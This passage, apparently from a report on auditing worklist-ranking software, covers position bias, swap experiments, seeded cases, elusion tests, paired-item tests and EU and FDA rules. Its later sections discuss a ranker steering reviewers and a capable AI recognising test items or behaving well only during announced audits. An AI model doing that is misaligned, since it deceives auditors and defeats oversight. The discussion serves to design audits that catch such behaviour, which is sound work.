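The first term depends only on the position and the second only on the item. Randomly swapping two items makes it possible to separate them. Suppose the software sometimes swaps the items at positions 1 and 40, and reviewers mark these shares as positive:

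| Item | Shown at position 1 | Shown at position 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 1st by the software | 48% | 24% |
| Ranked 40th by the software | 6% | 3% |

An ordinary log contains only the 48% and the 3%, and the other two numbers come from the swaps. Both the items ranked first and those ranked 40th get half as many positive marks at position 40 as at position 1, so reviewers examine position 40 half as often. At the same position, items that the software ranks first get eight times as many positive marks as those it ranks 40th. The 16-fold difference in the log is therefore the product of a twofold difference due to position and an eightfold difference due to the items themselves.

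The auditor can then correct old logs by inverse weighting, which means dividing each positive mark by the chance that reviewers examined its position. If reviewers marked 30 of the 1,000 items shown at position 40 in last year's log, and the chance that they examined that position was 0.5, they would have marked 30 / 0.5 = 60 of the same items at position 1.

For a week, Joachims and colleagues had a working search engine for scientific articles swap its top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions. After smoothing the results, they estimated that people examined the least-viewed positions about 12% as often as the top one. The effect is probably smaller for a radiologist who must open every scan, because people using a search engine can stop once they find what they want.

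If reviewers have a 12% chance of examining a position, inverse weighting counts each positive mark there as more than eight, so a few chance results can distort the total. In simulations, setting such small probabilities somewhat too high did little damage, but setting them too low could be harmful. Inverse weighting also can't recover anything from positions that nobody examines, because they have no marks to weight (the selective labels problem).

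#### Smaller swaps and natural ones

Swapping positions 1 and 40 puts the most suspicious item behind 39 others. Swapping neighbors delays an item by only one reading, and an auditor can multiply the ratios of examination rates between neighboring positions to compare distant ones. But if the examination rate halves between positions 1 and 40, it falls by only about 1.8% at each step, and detecting that would take an enormous sample. A reasonable compromise is to swap items ten places apart, where the rate falls by about 16%.

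Some companies may already have the data to measure the effect of order. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) uses logs from several rankers that would put the same item at different positions. This works like swapping items' positions on purpose, if the choice of ranker didn't depend on the items. A company that randomly assigns work to two rankers meets this condition. A company that replaced its ranker would need to check that the items and reviewers didn't change much between the periods it compares.

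### When order changes the judgment itself

The position model assumes that once reviewers examine an item, its position no longer matters. This assumption fails if reviewers trust the ranker or adjust their standard to the neighboring items. In search, people click on irrelevant results at the top because they trust the ranking. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) proves that inverse weighting can't in general correct for the effect of this trust on clicks.

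Suppose reviewers examine every item, marking 90% of positives and 20% of negatives at the top of the list, but only 70% of positives and 5% of negatives in the tail. The table shows the results a swap experiment would give for two groups of items.

| Share truly positive | Marked at the top | Marked in the tail | Tail divided by top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 37.5% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 27% | 11.5% | 0.43 |

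Reviewers examined the whole tail, but an auditor who relied on the position model would conclude that they examined only 68% or 43% of it, depending on the group. The mismatch between the two ratios is a useful warning that the model does not fit, since under the position model they would be equal, as in the earlier swap table.

Vardasbi and colleagues propose a correction that also subtracts the false alarms expected at each position. This gives (37.5 − 5) / (70 − 5), or 50%, for the first group in the tail and (11.5 − 5) / (70 − 5), or 10%, for the second. Both are correct, but the auditor has to know how often reviewers mark true positives and true negatives at that position. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) shows that the correction remains biased if those rates are inaccurate. The most direct way to measure them is with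 items whose true answers the auditor already knows.

### Seeded cases and artificial threats at airports

A seeded case is an item with a known answer that an auditor places in the worklist to measure how well reviewers do. Airports have long done this through threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes how the software then reveals whether it had added a threat, and also tells screeners when they have missed one.

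In the airport fatigue study mentioned earlier, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned screeners for four months to work either the usual 20 minutes at a time or up to 60. They measured detection using software that chooses the bags at random, so threats late in a shift are no harder on average than early ones.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether the method measures real skill. The study analyzed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years, along with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose detection rate for projected threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert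 test. But screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so the scores are better for comparing screeners or conditions than for estimating how many real threats get through.

#### Drawbacks of seeding

Some seeds look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws will score well without getting better at finding real threats.

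Seeds can also become too easy. At the airport that Buser and colleagues (2025) studied, detection rates rose over four years, perhaps partly because screeners got to know the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, they became harder to tell apart. The number of threats each screener had to see for a minimally reliable score rose from 93 to 189.

The system also recorded no usable data on false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect score. An auditor of a worklist should seed known negatives as well as known positives. Without the negatives, the auditor can't tell whether reviewers in the tail of the list are worse at spotting positives or need more evidence before flagging one.

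Seeding can change the behavior it is meant to measure, because it makes positives less rare. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* confirmed with airport screeners that prevalence shifts the decision criterion. Airports welcome this side effect because they want screeners to expect threats, but it is a problem for an auditor. In the earlier example of a tail with 10 bleeds among 820 scans, adding eight seeded bleeds would nearly double the prevalence and could hide the effect under study. The auditor should add seeds slowly and wait until the end of the test to give feedback.

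Organizations also have to keep the system running. *Aviation Security* (2016), from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that nearly 14% of airports submitted no projection results in fiscal year 2013. Officials attributed this to software problems that had kept projection switched off on new X-ray machines. When a contractor repeated local covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, which is a good reason not to let a team run its own seeding.

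To measure an order effect, the auditor should assign each seed at random to the top or the tail of the worklist, regardless of the ranker's score. The best seeds are real cases that the ranker once missed, since an obvious bleed would rarely end up in the tail.

### How many cases a test needs

The usual standard for planning an experiment is 80% power at 5% significance. This means that a real effect of the expected size has an 80% chance of showing up, while a test where there is no effect has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If reviewers catch a share p1 of positives in one position and p2 in another, the number of positives needed in each arm is about:

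n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The table applies this formula to one hypothetical effect and to several effect sizes from earlier sections.

| Effect | Fall in detection | Positives per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated change in judgment on head scans | 84% to 46% | 21 |
| Corner-case bug, first file to last | 61% to 36% | 59 |
| Hypothetical fall of ten points | 60% to 50% | 385 |
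| Norwegian mammograms, position 10 to 300 | 88.7% to 82.4% | 485 |
| Norwegian mammograms, position 10 to 60 | 88.7% to 87.7% | 16,300 |

Halving the effect a study aims to detect roughly quadruples the sample it needs, so almost no one can run a study large enough to detect the smallest effects. At a prevalence of 0.6%, finding 16,300 natural positives per arm would require 2.7 million X-rays per arm. Even LungIMPACT, with fewer than 300 cancers in each arm, could reliably detect only a fall of about ten points or more, such as from 80% to 70%.

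Seeding removes the problem of rarity but takes up reviewers' time. Suppose five radiologists each read one seeded scan a day. They would need about seven months to read the 770 scans needed to detect a ten-point fall, and 26 years to read the 32,600 needed to detect a one-point fall. Ten moderators who each review 1,500 posts a day, 1% of them seeded, would finish the smaller test in just over five days and the larger one in less than a year.

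With only 100 seeds in each arm, a small team can reliably detect a fall of about 20 points, which is enough to discover that reviewers practically stop looking in the tail. But if the team found no difference at all, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 14 points in each direction, so the team couldn't conclude that order is harmless.

These sample sizes assume that every reading is independent, but readings by the same person are related because some people are much better than others. Buser and colleagues (2023) found that in the airport trial, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. A small team should therefore give every reviewer seeds in both the top and the tail, and compare each person's results in the top with that person's results in the tail.

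### Delaying urgent cases for a test

An experiment that moves a suspected stroke down the list could worsen the patient's recovery. Working without a ranker is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps or the hospital hasn't adopted it yet, and much harder once the hospital has good evidence that it speeds up urgent treatment. Leaving order effects unmeasured can also harm patients, since the ranker is already delaying the positives it misses.

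An auditor can avoid much of the risk by only moving items up. The software picks low-ranked items at random, moves half of them up and leaves the other half in place. Comparing the two halves measures the harm done by a low rank, which is usually the main concern. If each reading takes five minutes, each promoted scan delays the scans it passes by five minutes. The software can insert promoted scans just below the urgent group so that urgent scans don't wait longer. This design can't show how reviewers would treat a high-ranked item if it came late.

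The auditor should also decide in advance when to stop. The national aviation authorities allowed Buser and colleagues (2023) to test longer screening sessions on condition that the researchers regularly monitored detection and stopped immediately if security was threatened. A hospital could set a similar limit on delays to critical cases and have someone outside the research team check the delays each week.

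Seeds use up reviewers' time, although they don't move real cases down the list. Reading 770 scans at five minutes each takes 64 hours, during which real patients wait. Someone must also withdraw each seed before it causes harm, such as when a doctor acts on a seeded scan or a programmer releases code with a planted bug.

Reviewers should know that the list contains seeds, even if they can't identify them. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, but Buser and colleagues (2025) recommend a higher standard of reliability when scores have consequences for individuals. Meeting that standard at their airport took an average of 214 threats per screener in each half-year. An audit of order effects requires only the combined results, so managers don't need to see individual scores.

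### Queue rules that limit the ranker's influence

Several of these tools can stay in place after the test and reduce how much any ranking matters. One is a second reviewer who works in a different order. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of positives read early and 50% of those read late, and two reviewers make unrelated mistakes.

| | Both use the same order | The second reverses it |
|---|---|---|
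| Positive that the ranker puts early | 84% caught | 80% caught |
| Positive that the ranker puts late | 75% caught | 80% caught |

If positives are equally common in both halves of the list, giving the two reviewers opposite orders raises the average only from 79.5% to 80%. This fits the English mammography trial, which found no significant gain from opposite orders. But in this example, the ranker no longer influences which positives the two reviewers catch. With a good ranker, most positives come early, so reversing the order would lower the total caught, and a team has to decide whether catching more of the misplaced positives is worth that loss.

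Permanently reserving some reviews for randomly chosen items, like the daily sample of 100 posts described earlier, shows a team what kinds of items the ranker is missing. It does little to protect a person threatened in a single low-ranked post, because that post has only about a 1% chance of being reviewed. A limit on how long items can wait protects individual items better, but only where reviewers have enough time to reach everything.

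Reviewers and their managers can also counteract the order more easily if they can see which items have received little attention. Rahman and colleagues suggest that code review tools display how much attention each file has received. A moderation team could similarly display the number of unopened posts in each category. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether such displays help reviewers find more bugs, and a reviewer could scroll quickly through a file just to have it counted as reviewed. A software team could plant a few known bugs in low-ranked files to check whether reviewers actually read them.

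## Testing whether a ranker is steering its reviewers

The experiments in the previous section measure how position affects reviewers. They might show that reviewers miss more bugs in low-ranked files, but they don't show whether the ranker puts the wrong files there. To find that out, an auditor has to examine the ranking itself, starting with a record of what reviewers saw.

### The records an audit needs

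For each item, the record should include the ranker's version and score, the position where the reviewer saw the item, the reviewer's identity, the time they opened the item, and their decision. The auditor also needs the true answer for as many items as possible.

You can't work out an X-ray's position on the worklist from its score alone. An X-ray with a middling score might be fifth on the list at 8 a.m. and fortieth at 10 a.m., after 35 with higher scores have arrived. A limit on waiting times could then move it to the front, or the radiologist could skip it.

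The test can't rely on the reviewer's decision alone to establish the correct answer for each case. If the ranker and the radiologist both missed a cancer, the test would count the scan as healthy and correctly ranked.

Some systems are hard to audit because they keep few records. The CV sorter re-ranks the pile after every label. It deletes the session after an hour without activity, or after eight hours at most, which protects applicants' data. But Mohammadi and colleagues note that anyone checking whether one group of applicants does worse must use a ranking the committee has exported. A ranking exported at the end doesn't show where each CV stood when a reviewer opened it.

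A ranker's version number may not show how it scored a particular list. When the committee has labeled few CVs, or nearly all its labels are the same, the CV sorter blends the trained model's estimate with its original similarity score. In simulations, one way of choosing CVs to label kept this blending on indefinitely. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that software report when such a rule is active. Otherwise, an auditor could assume that the same ranker produced two lists that the software had scored differently.

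### Sampling the tail

Lawyers routinely test for positives that nobody reviewed. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails for relevant ones, and software helps choose which emails people read. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes a check on the rest called an elusion test. Someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents and uses the share of relevant ones to estimate how many the whole discarded set contains.

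The same test works on the tail of a worklist. If a share p of the tail is positive, the chance that a random sample of n items contains no positives is about (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If an auditor samples 300 items and finds no positives, the 95% upper limit on p is about 1%. In a tail of 10,000 items, that still allows about 100 positives.

Suppose reviewers found 200 positives among the 2,000 items they read. If the tail holds another 100, they found only two thirds of the total. To lower the limit to 10 positives, the auditor would have to sample 3,000 items, more than the reviewers read, and find no positives.

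In a patent dispute over a portable neck fan, for example, the company Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a pile that seems to have held 590,706, and found two relevant ones, according to the ruling on FindLaw, a legal website. That is less than 0.1% of the sample, but at that rate the pile would have contained about 490 relevant documents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60 to 1,800.

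An elusion test alone can make a review look more thorough than it was, as ACEDS warns, because reviewers also make mistakes on the items they read. If 2% of the 1,800 items they cleared were positive, they missed 36 positives that a sample of the tail would not include. The auditor should therefore also sample the items that reviewers cleared and the ones they marked positive. In the neck-fan case, the sample included documents that reviewers had read and rejected, according to the law firm Sidley.

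Radiologists eventually read the low-ranked scans too, so the test in a hospital is to have another expert reread a sample of them. The expert shouldn't know which scans were ranked low, because knowing could change the standard they apply.

Random sampling can easily miss steering that targets a small group. Suppose the 20 threats from the earlier example, which a ranker placed too low for review, are somewhere in a tail of 10,000 posts. A sample of 300 gives each threat a 3% chance of selection, so it has a 54% chance of including none of them. The auditor would need to sample about 1,400 posts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. An auditor who already suspects the problem can search the tail for posts that mention the group and sample only those.

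Finding many positives in the tail of the worklist shows that the ranker missed them, but not that it is steering reviewers, because a merely inaccurate ranker would miss them too.

### Sorting the same items another way

An auditor can find misplaced items more efficiently by using an independent ranker. Suppose 200 posts are in the bottom half of a company's ranking but in the top tenth of an independent one. Experts read all 200 and find 40 violations. If 1% of the posts in that bottom half are violations, a random sample of 200 from it would contain about two. The 40 violations may also have something in common that explains why the company's ranker put them so low.

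This comparison depends on the two rankers being independent. If both were trained on the same moderators' labels, or both use the same language model, they will probably miss the same posts, and the comparison will be falsely reassuring. When the rankings differ, someone has to read the posts to find out which one is wrong.

The auditor should also sort the items by something crude, such as length or date. If the result is nearly the same as the ranker's list, the ranker may be relying on something that has little to do with an item's merits. Or the test items may be too easy to sort, as happened with the CV sorter.

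#### How length sorted the CVs

Real applications are private, so Mohammadi and colleagues had a language model write 300 CVs for a real computer science opening. They asked for four groups of 75, ranging from candidates who met all six of the posting's requirements to candidates who met none. The top two groups counted as relevant. After training, the tool distinguished relevant from irrelevant CVs with 95.7% accuracy.

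The researchers then sorted the CVs by length, and all 75 of the strongest candidates took the first 75 places because the language model had written longer CVs for better candidates. The shortest CV in the top group had 5,263 characters, and the longest in any other group had 5,243. On a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, length scored 0.994 and the trained tool 0.9997, so a high score on this measure couldn't show that the tool was better than sorting by length.

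An earlier check had missed this. The researchers had removed names, institutions, dates and publication venues from the CVs and looked for any that were too similar to one another, but they had not tested whether something irrelevant separated the groups.

Length was less useful for finding the last relevant candidates, because some of them had short CVs. The researchers therefore now rely on how much of the pile a committee must read to find 95% of the relevant CVs. Half the CVs were relevant, so even with a perfect order the committee would have to read 47.5% of the pile.

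To remove the clue, the researchers had another language model write 300 new CVs, each with a target length of 700 to 800 words. The table shows how much of each pile a committee would have to read.

| Order | Original CVs | CVs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| By length | 64% | 85% |
| By mentions of publication venues named in the posting | 98% | 48% |
| The tool, before any labels | 65% | 72% |
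| The tool, after training | 49% | 48% |

The trained tool did as well as before on a quarter of the CVs, which the researchers had kept out of its training. Before it was given any labels, the tool did worse on the new CVs, so some of its earlier success had come from length.

But once every CV was the same length, counting mentions of certain publication venues also ranked the candidates almost perfectly. The researchers had defined strong candidates partly by how many papers they had published in those venues, and keeping the CVs to one length made the mentions stand out more. A hiring committee may well care about venues, but when counting them works this well, a good result on these CVs is weak evidence of how the tool would handle a candidate whose strengths are harder to count. An auditor who fixes one such shortcut therefore has to test for others.

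#### An agreement score that fell for no good reason

The tool also shows reviewers how closely its four-level ratings match their own. In simulations with randomly chosen labels, a similar agreement score rose from 0.27 after 12 labels to 0.92 after 60, then fell to 0.87 after 120. An auditor who saw only this score might conclude that more labels had made the ranker worse.

The order hardly changed after the first 24 labels. The software assigns the four levels using fixed cutoffs. As its predictions became more confident, the scores moved toward the extremes and crossed the cutoffs, so CVs changed level without changing position. An auditor interested in the order should measure it directly.

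#### Asking about uncertain cases

The CV sorter has a button that suggests which CV to label next. The button originally suggested the CV the software was least certain about, a common way to train a model with few labels. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated how this would affect a committee's workload, counting every labeled CV as read.

| How the committee chose 120 CVs to label | Relevant CVs among the 120 | CVs read to find 95% of the relevant ones |
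|---|---|---|
| No labeling | – | 196 of 300 |
| At random | 61 | 207 of 300 |
| Those the software was least certain about | 22 | 245 of 300 |

The extra reading was nearly unavoidable. The committee had to find 143 of the 150 relevant CVs to reach 95%. The 120 uncertain CVs included only 22 relevant ones, so even with a perfect ranker the committee would have had to read at least 121 more, for a total of at least 241.

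Suggesting uncertain cases did have one advantage, as it was the only method that missed no relevant CVs in the test set. Random labeling missed 3% to 4% of them. The researchers still replaced the uncertain-case method with one that suggests CVs from across the whole range of scores.

Nobody had intended to make committees read more. The researchers found the problem by counting how many CVs people would have to read, and would have missed most of it if they had tested only the ranker's accuracy.

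### Whether rank depends on things that shouldn't matter

A ranker that scores code changes by their risk of a bug shouldn't score equally risky changes differently because of who or what wrote them. Comparing the average positions of AI-written and human-written changes doesn't test this, because if an AI coding tool makes fewer mistakes than people, its changes should rank lower on average.

The auditor can instead compare changes with the same score. Suppose 1,000 changes written by people and 1,000 written by AI all received a low score of 10, and later testing found bugs in 20 of the human changes and 60 of the AI ones. A score of 10 should mean the same risk whoever wrote the code. The AI-written changes were three times as likely to have bugs, so the ranker is putting them too low on the list.

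The comparison is fair only if engineers searched equally hard for bugs in both groups. If they tested AI-written code more thoroughly after release, they would find more bugs in it even if it had no more to begin with. Counting only the bugs that reviewers caught could cause the opposite error, because reviewers may miss more in changes they see late.

An auditor can also check whether similar items rank differently depending on which reviewer is on duty or how far into the shift it is. For example, a ranker that had learned to maximize agreement might rank doubtful posts higher when the moderator on duty rarely objects. If the company assigns moderators to shifts at random, each should receive a similar mix of posts in similar positions over time.

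Some differences have good explanations. A hospital may send complicated bone scans to a bone specialist, and scans that arrive at night may be more urgent than those that arrive during the day. Others will be due to chance. With ten reviewers and eight hours in a shift, there are 80 combinations to check, and at the usual 5% threshold about four would look suspicious even if nothing were wrong. The auditor should choose the most important comparisons in advance and confirm any surprising result on new data.

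This kind of test misses anything the auditor doesn't think to check. It also needs enough true answers. To reliably detect the difference between 2% and 6% in the code example, the auditor would need about 370 changes of each kind.

### Changing one detail at a time

A more direct test is to submit two versions of the same item that differ only in a label, such as the author's name. If the ranker scores them differently, the label must be the reason. If the ranker learns during use, the auditor has to start both runs from the same saved state and with the same list. Otherwise, the ranker might treat the second version differently because of something it learned in between.

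Mohammadi and colleagues swapped the names on their CVs, using four sets of names associated with different genders and ethnic groups. They used one fixed model for every run. They also changed the phone numbers, which should make no difference, to see how much scores vary for trivial reasons.

| Change to the CV | Average change in score, out of 100 | CVs that entered or left the top 75 |
|---|---|---|
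| Different phone number | 0.5 | 0 |
| Different name | 0.6–0.7 | 0 or 1 |
| Hidden affiliations | 1.0 | 2 |

Changing the name therefore had about as little effect as changing the phone number. The software removes names before scoring, but the test exposed a fault that made it overlook any name with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace". After a fix, the software still missed 3.4% of surnames.

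Affiliations could have a larger effect in practice, because the language model had invented the institutions. A tool trained on a real committee's labels might learn to favor famous universities, which it couldn't do with invented names.

Pairs show only the effect of the detail that changes. Removing a note that an AI wrote a piece of code doesn't remove the code's style, which a ranker could recognize and favor. The auditor could rewrite the code in another style, but might introduce a bug or fix one. The two versions would then differ in quality as well as style, so a difference in score would be hard to interpret.

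### Reviewing disagreements between people and AI

Many organizations already have another source of evidence in the cases where the AI and the reviewer disagreed. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes how a US health system used such cases to catch missed diagnoses. Between March 2020 and September 2022, an AI system analyzed 111,674 urgent CT scans for bleeding in the head, broken bones in the neck, and blood clots in the lungs.

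The health system added software that read the radiologists' reports. It alerted a quality team when a report was negative, the AI had found a likely problem, and the radiologist had never opened the AI's result. The team reviewed the 46 flagged cases and confirmed that the radiologist had missed a diagnosis in 26. In 85% of cases, staff corrected the record within 24 hours of the original report.

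This check is useful for patients and takes little work, since the team had to reread only 46 scans in two and a half years. But it has a large gap as an audit of the ranker. The AI had prioritized 12,412 scans as positive, and the other 99,262 could never trigger an alert, so nobody looked again if the AI and the radiologist both missed a bleed. The program also left out scans where the radiologist had seen the AI's result and rejected it.

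An auditor of a ranker would learn most from the opposite kind of disagreement, where the AI found nothing and the radiologist found a problem, because those cases show what the ranker puts too low. But if a low rank makes radiologists more likely to miss the problem, fewer of these disagreements will appear. In the earlier head-scan calculation, the AI missed ten bleeds both times, but an auditor counting disagreements would find about eight under FIFO and five in the ranked list.

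The experts in LungIMPACT reviewed disagreements in both directions, but they would have missed cases where the AI and the report made the same error. An audit can find such cases by also rereading a random sample of scans on which the AI and the reviewer agreed. If one in a thousand of these scans contains a missed diagnosis, the auditor will have to reread about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

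Disagreement can also be a poor guide to where a person's attention is most useful. Tan and colleagues used up to 3,408 conference papers to test ways of choosing which three of ten aspects a person should assess. Their best rule predicted a paper's overall score almost as well as human assessments of all ten. Choosing by disagreement between the AI and the human did substantially worse. They used a language model to extract the human assessments from existing reviews, so the result might differ if people assessed each aspect from scratch.

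### Why a failed test doesn't prove intent

All these tests detect patterns, and a ranker that isn't steering its reviewers can still produce a suspicious pattern. For example, the code ranker described earlier misplaced AI-written changes only because it was trained on human-written code. It would still fail the comparison of equally scored changes, and probably the comparison with an independent ranker.

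To find out why the ranker places AI-written changes too low, the auditor needs to know how the company trained it and chose between versions. Suppose the company kept the version that reviewers agreed with most often. It could choose again using bugs found in later testing instead of reviewers' agreement. If AI-written changes then moved to positions that matched their risk, selecting for agreement was probably the cause. If they stayed too low, the training examples would be a more likely explanation.

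Evidence that someone planned the order would have to come from elsewhere, such as the ranker's settings or messages between employees. An AI system that chose the order by itself might leave no such evidence.

A ranker that steers its reviewers could also pass the tests. It might affect too few items to show up in a sample, or respond to a detail the auditor didn't think to vary.

#### Rankers that recognize a test

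Another weakness of tests with artificial items is that a ranker might treat those items differently from real ones. Someone could program it to do so, or a capable AI system might detect that it was handling test material. Two CVs that are identical except for the name are an obvious clue, and items written by a language model may contain subtler ones, such as the link between length and quality in the original 300 CVs. Nothing suggests that the CV sorter recognizes tests. But if a ranker can recognize them, good results on artificial items reveal little about how it ranks real ones, although bad results are still evidence against it.

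For this reason, checks on live work should come first. The auditor can choose a random sample of real items after the software has ranked them and reviewers have worked through the list. The ranker can't give the sampled items special treatment, because nobody had chosen them when it set the order. The same applies to comparisons with an independent ranker and to checks of whether rank depends on the author or the shift, as long as the auditor gets real logs before the company can edit them.

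Live checks are slower and give outsiders access to private scans or messages. A ranker could also behave well during an audit the company had announced. Ongoing checks of small samples avoid this problem better than a large annual audit. Paired items are still useful for follow-up, such as testing whether the author's name explains a pattern in the live data.

### Who can demand an audit

In the United States, the FDA reviews triage software for scans before companies can sell it. Current federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require companies to show that software for marking suspicious areas or helping diagnose them improves readers' performance. The triage rule still doesn't require this, but it does require separate results for important patient groups and equipment types.

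In October 2025, the FDA received a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology AI, including triage software, from this review under certain conditions. It refused in April 2026, citing the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring products after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The agency can therefore still ask for evidence before a new product reaches hospitals. But the triage rule doesn't require companies to test for steering, or give hospitals and patients a right to demand such tests.

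#### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will impose broader duties on high-risk systems, but most of those duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

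Annex III of the AI Act covers systems for emergency patient triage and for filtering or evaluating job applicants. It doesn't list social media moderation or code review. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission offers draft guidance on risk classification* (2026), emergency triage tools that qualify as medical devices must comply with medical device law as well as the AI Act.

PLMJ's *Classification of high risk AI systems* explains that the exemption for preparatory tasks applies only to Annex III systems. A ranker that is high-risk because it is a medical device therefore doesn't qualify. An exempt system must also not significantly influence decisions, so evidence that a ranker's order changes what reviewers decide could undermine a claim to the exemption.

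CV rankers face another obstacle because scoring applicants on their suitability for a job probably counts as profiling. A system that falls under Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, as a lawyer emphasizes in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

The company makes the first judgment about whether its system is high-risk, and national authorities supervise it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with that judgment but aren't binding. A company that claims the exemption must still register its system in an EU database, according to the law firm Steptoe.

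Several of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would help an auditor. The system must automatically record events, and organizations that use it must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the system continues to learn in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later training. The July amendments did not change these provisions, but the Act doesn't specifically require the logs to show the order that reviewers saw.

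The Act also requires that the people who oversee a system be able to override its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. A radiologist can override an AI's diagnosis by writing a different one, but overriding the order of a worklist is harder because by the time the radiologist reaches a low-ranked scan, it has already been delayed and the radiologist may already be tired. Meaningful oversight of a worklist would probably have to include the ability to sort it another way and information about what reviewers tend to miss near the bottom of the list.

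National authorities will enforce most of these duties, and the EU's AI Office will enforce them for some systems. The July regulation allows the Office to order access to a system, require a company to keep its data, inspect its premises and appoint independent auditors. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain a company's documentation through the national authorities. An equality body could use this power to investigate a CV ranker. An applicant can complain to an authority but can't order an audit.

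Many rankers now in use may be exempt from these duties for years. A system put on the market before the rules take effect will have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030.

Where no regulator requires an audit, a buyer can ask for one in the contract, and a court can sometimes order one. The law firm Hunton describes a lawsuit in which the court found an elusion test reasonable and proportionate, even though the two sides had already agreed on their search terms. The opposing side would receive any relevant documents found in the sample and could use them to ask for a wider search.
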